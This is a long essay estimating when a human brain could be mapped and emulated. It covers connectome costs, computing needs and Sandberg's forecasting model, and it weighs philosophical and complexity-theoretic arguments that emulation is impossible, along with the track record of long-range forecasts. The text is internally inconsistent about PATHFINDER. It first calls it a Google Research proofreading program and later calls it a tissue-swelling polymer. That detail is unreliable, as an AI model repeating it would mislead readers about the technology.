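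Proofreading also makes the cost per neuron in fish or worms a poor guide to the cost per neuron in humans. Schons reports that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Each mouse neuron also requires imaging about 20 times as much tissue, because a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but is 10,000 times as large.

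If each human neuron took 40 hours to proofread, proofreading all of them would take 1.7 billion person-years, at 2,000 working hours per year. PATHFINDER, a program released by Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. That would still leave more than 20 million person-years of work, compared with 33 for the fly's brain. A human connectome is therefore practical only if people do almost none of the checking. If mapping costs $1,000 per neuron today, the whole map would cost $86 trillion, and the same cost trend would take 52 years to bring that down to $100 billion.

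The trend rests on very few projects. Zanichelli and colleagues plot three major ones, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, along with experts' estimates of current costs. The worm's 302 neurons at $16,500 each add up to about $5 million, while roughly 100,000 zebrafish neurons at $100 each come to $10 million. The later project spread a similar total cost across about 300 times as many neurons, so much of the apparent saving may come from sharing the cost of equipment and expertise. A larger brain would spread those costs further, but it would also include larger, more expensive neurons.

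Comparing worms with worms avoids this problem. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that the first worm connectome took about a decade, while a team in 2021 finished eight in two years. That is a fortyfold speedup, so speed doubled about every seven years. The largest human samples mapped so far contain about a millionth of a brain. Mapping a whole brain in the time one of those samples took would require a millionfold speedup, which would take about 140 years at the worm rate. But the worm rate is probably slower than what is possible, because nobody had a strong reason to map worms as fast as they could. Much of the recent investment has gone into automating work on larger brains.

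Estimates for the mouse have recently fallen much faster than the long-run trend. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of a complete mouse connectome at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and estimated that the work might take 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the low hundreds of millions. He attributes the drop to PATHFINDER, a polymer that swells brain tissue to 20 times its normal size so ordinary microscopes can image it, and to protein labels that give each neuron its own colour.

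These are estimates of a project that nobody has carried out, so they can't show that the cost has really fallen that much. There will soon be evidence from a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and prepare for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the mouse estimate by 1,000 and assuming current prices for microscopes and storage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience over the past 20 years at roughly $0.5 billion a year. At that rate, paying for one map would take the entire budget for 200 years. A forecast of centuries could therefore come true because nobody raised more money, even if the technology worked.

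### Storing the map and running the model

Storage is a smaller obstacle. The images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that can shrink such data up to 128-fold. If these methods worked equally well on images of a human brain, they would reduce the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

Running a simple model may not require much better computers than today's either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The largest graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems) they mention hold 288 gigabytes each, so 4,500 to 9,000 of them could store the model. Schons estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs and warns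 that they would spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating.

Researchers at Fudan University in China ran into this problem in 2024, when they simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The model ran 120 times slower than a brain. They simulated about five minutes of biological time, which takes about ten hours at that speed. They had guessed the connections from an MRI scan and given each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. If the usable speed doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip has, the 120-fold gap would close in about 14 years. But links between chips may improve more slowly than the chips, and a realistic number of synapses would add to the traffic between them.

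If simple models of neurons are enough, a lack of computing power could delay an emulation by years or decades, but there is little reason to expect a delay of centuries. The length of the delay is much less certain if an emulation has to track the chemistry inside cells.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg included this uncertainty in his 2014 model of human whole brain emulation, instead of assuming one level of detail. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that a computer runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Each of its 100,000 runs works out a date as follows:

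1. It draws the level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed models of neurons' electrical behaviour, with a standard deviation of one level on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. This fixes how much computing power the emulation needs.
2. It draws a budget for computers between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It takes a random sample of historical data on computing power per dollar and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough power.
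4. It picks a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and adds a scanning time with an average of about ten years and a standard deviation of ten.
5. Starting from the same year, it adds a separate time for the neuroscience needed to turn the scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

Suppose that in one run computers are good enough in 2058, scanning research starts in 2030 and takes 12 years, and the neuroscience takes 35. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2065, so the emulation arrives in 2065. (These dates are invented to show the method.)

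Half of the successful runs had succeeded by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. Hardware was the last thing to be ready in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg thinks that if nobody succeeds this century, there may still be about a 10% chance that somebody will later.

The latest dates are mostly due to hardware. In the runs that produce them, emulation needs a great deal of computing power, and the S-shaped curve barely reaches that level before flattening. If the curve flattens any lower, the run never succeeds, as happens in the 20% of scenarios mentioned earlier. The historical data do little to narrow down where the curve ends up. Sandberg's 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 is 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second, spanning 37 orders of magnitude.

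Replacing the S-shaped curve with a pure exponential removes the ceiling, so computers eventually become fast enough for any emulation. But with the same assumptions about brains, the median date for emulation moves from 2064 to 2115, because the exponential follows the slower long-term trend and gives less weight to the rapid improvement after 2000. The middle half of the dates runs from 2101 to 2129.

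The model almost never produces a wait of centuries for neuroscience, because Sandberg gave that step a standard deviation of only 30 years, and a 200-year delay is more than six times that. People who expect the work to take centuries mostly doubt this step. If the neuroscience instead had a median of 40 years and a lognormal spread with a log standard deviation of 1.5, about 14% of runs would need more than 200 years for it alone. Both of these numbers are invented, but they aren't obviously less reasonable than Sandberg's.

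Sandberg calls neuroscience the hardest part of his model to estimate, and says researchers will learn which past projects it resembles only when it is too late for the comparison to help. He also says the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is still more useful than a bare date, because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast shifts.

Some of the inputs to Sandberg's model already look incomplete. He modelled processing speed but not storage, which he expected to become adequate many years sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the links between chips bigger obstacles than processing speed. Sandberg also left out the cost of energy, although some runs needed more electricity than the world produced.

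### Forecasts for 2063 and the late 2040s

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) examined whether human brain emulation could arrive by 2063. They identified four technologies it requires: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment. They thought the biggest uncertainties were whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could collect large amounts of data from living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and considered the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

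Their date of 2063 is close to Sandberg's median of 2064, but the agreement is weaker than it seems, because Eth and colleagues chose a date 50 years away and then asked whether emulation was plausible by then. The most likely of their four scenarios could also have a probability well below one half. Their judgement does take account of data from living brains, for which Sandberg's model has no separate input. If the necessary probes follow the slow electrode trend, an emulation that depends on recording most of the brain looks unlikely by either date.

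Writing more recently in Asimov Press, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. A human emulation would follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which extends his range to almost 2100. He expects the human emulation to be a generic brain without any particular person's memories.

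He describes these figures as optimistic. They also require prices to keep falling, because a human emulation cannot cost tens of billions of dollars if the connectome alone costs $100 billion. On the long-run trend, a map would still cost several hundred billion dollars in the late 2040s, even starting from $100 per neuron. His date therefore depends on the recent, much faster progress continuing beyond the small animals where most of it has been tested.

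### What the curves leave out

The formula at the start of this section depends on a required level, which nobody knows for emulation. Schons points out that scientists might discover that an accurate model of a neuron requires hundreds of kinds of molecular label instead of a few. That could add decades even if every measured trend continued. Scientists could also find that much of the chemistry doesn't matter, in which case the trends would reach the required level sooner.

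Researchers would also need to infer how neurons function from a map of their structure. Jain and Lichtman suggest training software on tissue for which researchers have a map and some recordings, so that it learns to estimate the values a map leaves out. The cost of a connectome could keep falling for decades whether or not this works, so a more useful measure would be how accurately the software predicts the responses of neurons in an animal it wasn't trained on. If researchers published that score every few years, forecasters could extrapolate it as they now extrapolate neuron counts.

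Understanding doesn't grow as fast as the amount of data either. Stevenson and Kording also tested how well models could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others in a recording. Musacchio explains that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded. If that number doubles every 7.4 years, accuracy rises by only about the same amount every 7.4 years. These recordings missed most of the relevant neurons, and accuracy should level off once a recording includes most of a neuron's inputs, so the result may be a poor guide to what happens when coverage is nearly complete.

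Testing an emulation is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that go beyond predicting activity and check how a model behaves in a body and responds when someone disturbs its neurons. In March 2025, zebrafish researchers took a step in that direction by publishing a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict one larva's brain activity, using recordings of about 70,000 of its neurons. No comparable benchmark exists for a whole human brain, and nobody could record enough of one to build such a benchmark in the same way.

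### What would have to stall for centuries to follow?

For a human connectome to be centuries away, mapping costs would have to fall far more slowly than they have so far. At a starting cost of $100 per neuron, a $100 billion connectome would be 200 years away only if the cost halved every 31 years, compared with every 5.3 years since 1986. At a starting cost of $1,000, it would have to halve every 21 years. Costs could fall this slowly if automatic proofreading failed on human neurons or if funding collapsed, but nothing in the record so far suggests that they will.

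Computing would cause the delay only if the brain had to be modelled in great detail and computers stopped improving, or improved very slowly, before they could run such a model. Sandberg's results vary so widely that nobody can rule this out. But most people who predict that the work will take centuries give a different reason, usually that too little is known about how brains work.

Recording every neuron in a human brain would take about 178 years from today if light never reached deep enough into a large living brain and electrodes returned to their old doubling time of 7.4 years. But this would delay emulation only if scientists also found no way to work out what neurons do from dead tissue and partial recordings. Such a method would make most of the recordings unnecessary.

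Inferring function from structure is therefore the step where a delay of centuries is easiest to imagine. It could remain unsolved even if maps kept getting cheaper and computers faster at the measured rates. Researchers have only recently had animals with both detailed brain maps and large recordings of neural activity to practise on, so there isn't yet a trend in how well they can make this inference.

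## Is there a sound argument that it can never be done?

A step that could stay unsolved for centuries could also stay unsolved forever. Measured trends describe how fast researchers are moving, not whether they can reach the goal, so anyone who says "never" needs a separate argument.

"Never" can mean several things. A goal may be impossible in principle, meaning that logic or the laws of nature rule it out. It may be impracticable, meaning that it would take more time, money or computing power than anyone will ever have. Or it may be so ill-defined that nobody could tell whether they had reached it.

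Every brain grows from a fertilised egg, so no law of nature stops matter from doing what a brain does. It could still be impossible for people to explain how a brain does it, or for a digital computer to do the same.

### Can human minds explain consciousness?

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, a view philosophers call mysterianism. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that the correct theory of this property would be no more miraculous than a theory of how the liver makes bile. But he thinks human minds can't form the concept of this property, much as monkeys can't form the concept of an electron. In 2000 he was still calling the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery", according to Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate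 Mystery*.

McGinn considers whether people could find P by examining their own experience or the brain. We learn from introspection what pain is like, but not how it depends on neurons. When we look at the brain, we see things arranged in space, and he can't imagine any spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious.

Scientists often infer things they can't see. McGinn replies that they do this by extending what they can see, for example by picturing molecules as very small objects, and add only what they need to explain their data. In his view everything physical has a purely physical explanation, so data about the brain would never give anyone a reason to introduce P. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if people still formed their concepts through perception and introspection.

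If McGinn is right, nobody will ever fully explain the brain. But his argument doesn't affect emulation, and one of its premises, that every physical event has a physical explanation, supports it. Speech and movement are physical events, so if the premise is true, scientists could in principle find and copy the causes of everything a person says and does without knowing P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. McGinn mentions Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of behaviour might also be beyond human understanding, but he regards consciousness as a different level of mystery.

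The builders of an emulation might never know whether it was conscious. That uncertainty would matter to anyone who wanted to upload their mind, but it wouldn't stop the emulation from working.

McGinn's argument isn't conclusive even about consciousness. He calls the long history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so his argument depends heavily on his claim about what data can reveal. The weak point of that claim is that he considers introspection and brain research separately. Experimenters can stimulate a person's brain and ask her what she feels, and a theory that has to explain both kinds of data can't leave experience out.

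McGinn could answer that such a theory would only list correlations and leave us as baffled as before. But people can discover and test a theory without ever finding it intuitive, as physicists did with quantum mechanics. The title of a reply to McGinn, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), sums up this distinction.

He also argues that people can't conceive of what echolocation feels like to a bat, and so can't grasp a theory that explains it. That might prevent a general theory of consciousness, but it wouldn't prevent a theory of human consciousness.

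### Can a brain describe itself?

Pieter Goltstein mentioned to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that some people doubt any system can fully describe itself from within. One version of this argument is an endless regress, in which a brain that contained a complete description of itself would have to describe the part that holds the description, then the description inside that part, and so on.

Computer programs can avoid this regress. The logician Stephen Kleene proved it in 1938 with his recursion theorem, which covers any computable procedure Q that takes the text of a program and an input x. For every such Q there is a program e that satisfies

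e(x) = Q(e, x) for every input x.

So e can do anything a computer could do with a full copy of e's text, even if no one gives e the copy. For example, it can print its own text or count its own instructions.

An instruction in English can do the same thing:

*Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"*

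Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words don't need to contain a copy of themselves, because the person writes them twice.

Kleene's theorem removes the supposed logical obstacle, but it doesn't show that a brain could hold a record of everything in it at a given moment. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ states, so recording which state it is in generally takes all n bits. A person therefore couldn't memorise the strength of every synapse in her own brain.

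But nobody has to, because researchers together can record and use far more than any one of them could remember. Neuroscientists mostly study the brains of other people or animals, and they keep the results outside their own heads. If someone imaged a whole human brain, the zettabytes of data would go into data centres. The host of Metacast's podcast episode *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?* describes the history of neuroscience as small contributions from hundreds or thousands of people, none of whom could know how important their piece would be.

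A related argument is that there are limits to how well a person can predict her own decisions, because if someone tells her what she is about to choose, she can choose something else. Those limits don't prevent other people from working out how her brain makes decisions.

The self-description argument has some force if one person has to understand the complete explanation. Emily Murphy doubts that a single human brain could comprehend such complexity, and she may well be right. But probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner in full detail, and people still build airliners that work. Building an emulation wouldn't require anyone to understand all of it either.

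### Do brains do something that computers can't?

A function is computable if someone could work out its value for any input by following a fixed list of steps. In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine with unlimited memory, the Turing machine, that can compute anything a digital computer can. He also proved that it cannot do some precisely defined tasks. For example, no Turing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. If thinking depended on a task like this, no digital computer could emulate a brain, however fast.

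The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding is non-computable. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for proving statements. Take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G(F), that is true but that F can't prove. Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

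1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that F proves only true statements, and therefore that G(F) is true.
3. F can't prove G(F).
4. So mathematicians can establish something that F doesn't capture, which contradicts the supposition.

Known physics, including quantum mechanics, seems to be computable, at least approximately. Penrose therefore suggested that brains use some undiscovered physics that connects quantum mechanics with gravity.

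Critics usually reject step 2. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, mathematicians would have to know that F, a system describing all their own reasoning, was consistent. Such a system might be far too long to check, and they might not recognise it as a description of their reasoning.

Mathematicians' reasoning may not be consistent. Gottlob Frege thought he had found a secure foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. Turing made a similar objection in 1950, pointing out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from the limits on machines.

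Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. But an emulation has to reproduce an actual brain, not an ideal mathematician. Its program would calculate how neurons change from moment to moment. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the emulated mathematician from saying "G(F) is true", for good reasons or bad ones, just as the original might.

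The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel reach a similar conclusion in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*, which the Nicolelis Lab describes as refuting the possibility that any Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book, write that Cicurel was one of the founders of Blue Brain, a project to create a synthetic brain by reverse engineering. They explain that in the book's theory, complex brains combine digital signals with analogue ones, which are electromagnetic fields produced by neurons. Nicolelis and Cicurel claim that nobody can compute how these fields arise or what they do.

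An analogue quantity can still be computable to any useful accuracy. A computer can't store a voltage to infinitely many decimal places, but it can store as many as a task requires, and engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields this way when they design aerials. According to *Turing is among us*, nobody has invented a computational mechanical process that a Turing machine couldn't in theory approximate with arbitrary precision. The remaining errors would matter only if they were larger than the brain's own noise. Nicolelis and Cicurel would need to show that the brain's electromagnetic fields have effects that are larger than this noise and that no approximation can capture.

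Nicolelis gave several other reasons in an interview with Kathleen Miles of Noema Magazine, including that people misuse the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules. He is right that this thesis isn't a law of nature and doesn't prove that brains are computable. Supporters of digital emulation rely on an assumption about the physics of neurons that could be wrong, but known physics gives little reason to think it is.

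Nicolelis also compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, which people can't reliably predict. But an unpredictable system can still be computable. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now, but the storms in their computer models still behave like storms. Similarly, an emulation could behave as a person might have behaved without matching what he actually did second by second. Nicolelis says nobody can predict what he will search for online tomorrow. An exact biological copy of him probably couldn't either, because small random differences between the two brains would grow.

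His remaining objection is that brains evolved through a long series of random events, and that nobody can reverse engineer something they haven't built. But people usually reverse engineer things that somebody else built, and biologists worked out how the heart pumps blood by studying hearts, without building one or repeating its evolution.

It also doesn't matter for emulation whether the brain is a computer, because computers routinely simulate things that aren't computers, such as storms. The Transmitter's *The brain, in theory* argues that the brain isn't literally a computer, because nobody can program it, and treats whether brains compute as a separate question.

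If brains turned out to be non-computable, this would rule out an accurate digital emulation, but not a machine that used the same physics as a brain. It wouldn't rule out an explanation either, because something non-computable can still be described precisely. For example, no computer can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but one sentence is enough to define that task.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

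Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building a human-like AI by training it on data is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They conclude that the engineer's task is NP-hard, which they describe as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large family that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Nobody knows a method for solving all of these that stays practical as they get larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

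Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the theorem before criticizing it. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a person's behaviour in it. She then has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here Bₛ is the set of behaviours acceptable in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures the size of the problem. The fraction is the chance of picking an acceptable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. Because the margin can be small and Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, a proof that the task is intractable would be impressive.

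The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists know to be hard. The problem starts with a set of inputs and their yes-or-no answers. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to tell which. If Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any data, she could apply it to these examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible.

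Guerzhoy objects that Ingenia only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. The proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, so it shows that some data are too hard to learn from, but not that human behaviour is among them.

He illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable too, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The same reasoning would apply even to telling bright images from dark ones.

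One possible repair is to point out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are practically impossible to predict, such as encrypting messages by hand with a secret random key. Guerzhoy answers that we would learn nothing interesting about human-like AI from failing to predict the encrypted messages without the key. People also usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and data that included their written steps would be easier to learn from.

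A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier for a learning system to find. The network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to images, and nobody has proved that an equally suitable design for human behaviour is impossible. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it can be learned.

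The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) summarizes the theorem as showing that the learning problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This leaves open whether the right assumptions would make it manageable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of computational limit they involve. It uses the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, along with Guerzhoy's criticism, as an example of how stating an argument formally can reveal its flaws. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim that the proof shows human-like AI to be infeasible.

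Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning from behaviour. Researchers who want to emulate a brain can also look inside it, the same advantage they had against the search-space argument.

Emulation may still depend on one difficult learning problem, inferring what neurons do from their structure. But a theorem about arbitrary data can't show how hard that problem is, for the same reason that it can't show how hard it is to label photographs.

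### Does understanding the brain have an end?

Several neuroscientists say "never" because every answer raises new questions. If complete understanding means having no questions left, they are almost certainly right, but by that standard nobody will ever completely understand a computer chip either. Engineers can explain how an old processor runs its programs. Someone could still ask how impurities in the silicon affect each transistor, or why the atoms are arranged as they are, but nobody concludes from this that people have failed to reverse engineer the chip.

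An endless process can also get close enough for a particular purpose in a limited time. If each round of research halved the errors in a model's predictions, the errors would never reach zero, but after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original error would remain. Neuroscience may not progress so smoothly, and a late discovery could matter as much as an early one. Researchers can find out whether that happens, but the fact that questions never run out doesn't settle it.

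Matthew Cobb, a biologist and historian of science at the University of Manchester, gives a historical reason to expect that scientists will understand the brain only in fragments for a long time. He writes in TÜV SÜD's *Genealogy of the brain* that the anatomist Nicolaus Steno proposed in 1665 to treat the brain as a machine and take it apart to see how it works. The machine people had in mind then kept changing, from hydraulic devices and clockwork to a telegraph network and a telephone exchange, and since the 1950s to a computer. Each comparison suggested new experiments but also limited what scientists could imagine, and Cobb suspects that the computer comparison may be reaching its limits.

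He adds that brains evolved over more than 500 million years, so there is little reason to expect them to work like machines that people design. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that a brain region does one job, then found that other regions contribute to that job and that the first region also does other things. Scientists can now give a mouse a memory of a smell it has never encountered, but they still don't clearly understand how even tens of neurons work together.

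According to Cobb, many neuroscientists expect slow, piecemeal progress because no grand unified theory of the brain is about to appear. When Kalb (2020) asked him in *Q&A with Matthew Cobb* why the field was still at the very beginning, he supposed it was because the brain is "far more complicated than we ever imagined". Science News' *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience* raises the possibility that there is no theory of the brain to find.

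If so, the search for a few general principles that explain the whole brain would fail. Scientists could still explain the brain's circuits one at a time, and Cobb favours starting with the tiny brains of worms and maggots. An emulation doesn't need a unified theory, although a brain made of many special-purpose parts would take more work to measure.

Cobb writes that science is the only method that can lead to a proper understanding of the human brain, and that "it will reach it, eventually". He also describes how, in the 1870s, many researchers concluded that it might never be possible to explain consciousness. Scientists today are more confident, but 150 years later they still haven't explained it. This history suggests that a shortage of ideas doesn't prove the task impossible, but it gives little reason to expect the shortage to end soon.

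### What can "if ever" rest on?

A forecaster who says "if ever" thinks there is a noticeable chance that the goal will never be reached. The problem of endless questions can't justify that estimate. If "complete" means that no questions remain, the probability of success is close to zero by definition, regardless of the evidence about brains. If it means something narrower, the forecaster has to define it before anyone can estimate a probability.

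Arguments from impossibility in principle probably justify only a little doubt about emulation. Nobody has shown that brains depend on anything non-computable, and McGinn's argument concerns only the explanation of consciousness. Explaining consciousness is the one goal that has a serious possibility of being strictly impossible, though his argument falls well short of proving that it is.

Impracticability is a much better basis for "if ever". Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that digital emulation of a human brain is possible in principle, a 75% chance that it is practicable if so, and an 85% chance that people then keep working on it for long enough. These numbers are invented, but together they give

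0.95 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

The result would rise only to 0.64 if emulation were certain to be possible in principle, and to 0.81 if it were certain to be practicable.

Anyone who argues that the work is impracticable has to state how much of some resource it needs and why nobody will ever have that much. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to do this for computing time. Sandberg's upper limit on computing power could support the same kind of argument against emulation, but only if brains have to be modelled in roughly molecular detail. Experiments on small animals can test whether they do. If models of fly and fish brains keep failing with simple neurons, and succeed only when researchers add the chemistry inside each cell, "if ever" will become a more reasonable forecast for the human brain.

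## How far can a forecast of this length be trusted?

Some forecasts that reach centuries ahead are very reliable. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, gives the example of eclipses, which astronomers can predict decades or even centuries in advance. They know the laws that govern the moon's orbit, and no discovery in the meantime will change the date. The date when someone reverse engineers the brain, however, depends mostly on what people discover and what research they fund. Researchers have checked old predictions to find out how well people forecast developments of this kind.

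### Predictions about AI

Human-level AI is a similar goal, and people have long published predictions of when it will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them included a date for when a machine would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

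The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that people like a date close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

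Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. They both agreed that the finding rested on an error.

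Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years and 8% in more than 75. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they suggest that the people most committed to a goal expect it soonest. The same may be true of people who work on brain emulation.

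A forecast of centuries avoids the suspicious 15-to-25-year range, but it is even safer for the person making it, who will be dead before the time is up. Torsten Wiesel, for example, thought understanding the brain would take at least a century, a period that ends in 2098.

### Hard work or new ideas?

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at any. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well on tasks they repeat often and can break into parts, especially when they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has reverse engineered a human brain, and someone who predicts that it will take centuries won't live to learn whether they were right.

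They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work, such as making a video game, that will succeed if enough people do it for long enough. Experienced managers can estimate how long it will take. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what a proof has to show.

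Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, turned these ideas into a scheme for judging predictions. It repeats the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but the scheme doesn't depend on it. The first step is to identify what supports a prediction:

- a model of causes;
- a trend, extended without explaining it;
- a comparison with past cases;
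- a philosophical argument;
- the judgement of an expert or a non-expert.

The next steps are to restate the prediction so that evidence could prove it wrong, and to look for hidden assumptions. To test a trend, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They think Moore's law passes this test, because it has outlasted several changes of technology. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which also covers biological evolution, fails it, because a meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years.

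By this standard, most forecasts that reverse engineering the brain will take centuries are weak. Wiesel and Miller relied on their own judgement. The thousand years in Turing's wager come from a philosophical argument, and the 220 years for recording every neuron come from extrapolating a trend. Sandberg's model of emulation is the only detailed model of causes, and it rarely gives a forecast of centuries.

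Armstrong and colleagues treat brain emulation as a plan people could carry out, and say it is one of the few routes to AI with a convincing case that hard work alone would be enough. In the talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) called the emulation forecasts the best available because they break the problem into steps, state their assumptions, allow some feedback and include several ways to succeed. Yet Sandberg's simulated dates were spread over the whole century. Armstrong concluded that weaker forecasts should be at least as uncertain about both earlier and later dates. His own 80% range for human-level AI was 5 to 100 years.

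The claim that brain emulation only requires steady work is reasonable for slicing tissue, imaging it and building computers. It is much less convincing for working out what neurons do from their structure, which nobody has managed for a whole worm. If that requires a new idea, predicting when it will happen is about as hard as predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

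Luke Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, because his employer, a charitable funder, relies on them. He searched for studies and commissioned a new one, but still learned little (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be true or false depending on what counts as high-IQ, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their results hard to judge, because getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each but a terrible one for someone who was 90% confident.

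Muehlhauser also found that researchers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasters with, so they couldn't tell difficult predictions from easy ones. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. He complains that people on both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting mostly argue from hand-picked examples.

"Centuries, if ever" usually has the same faults, though the 2024 survey of neuroscientists did at least ask how confident people were.

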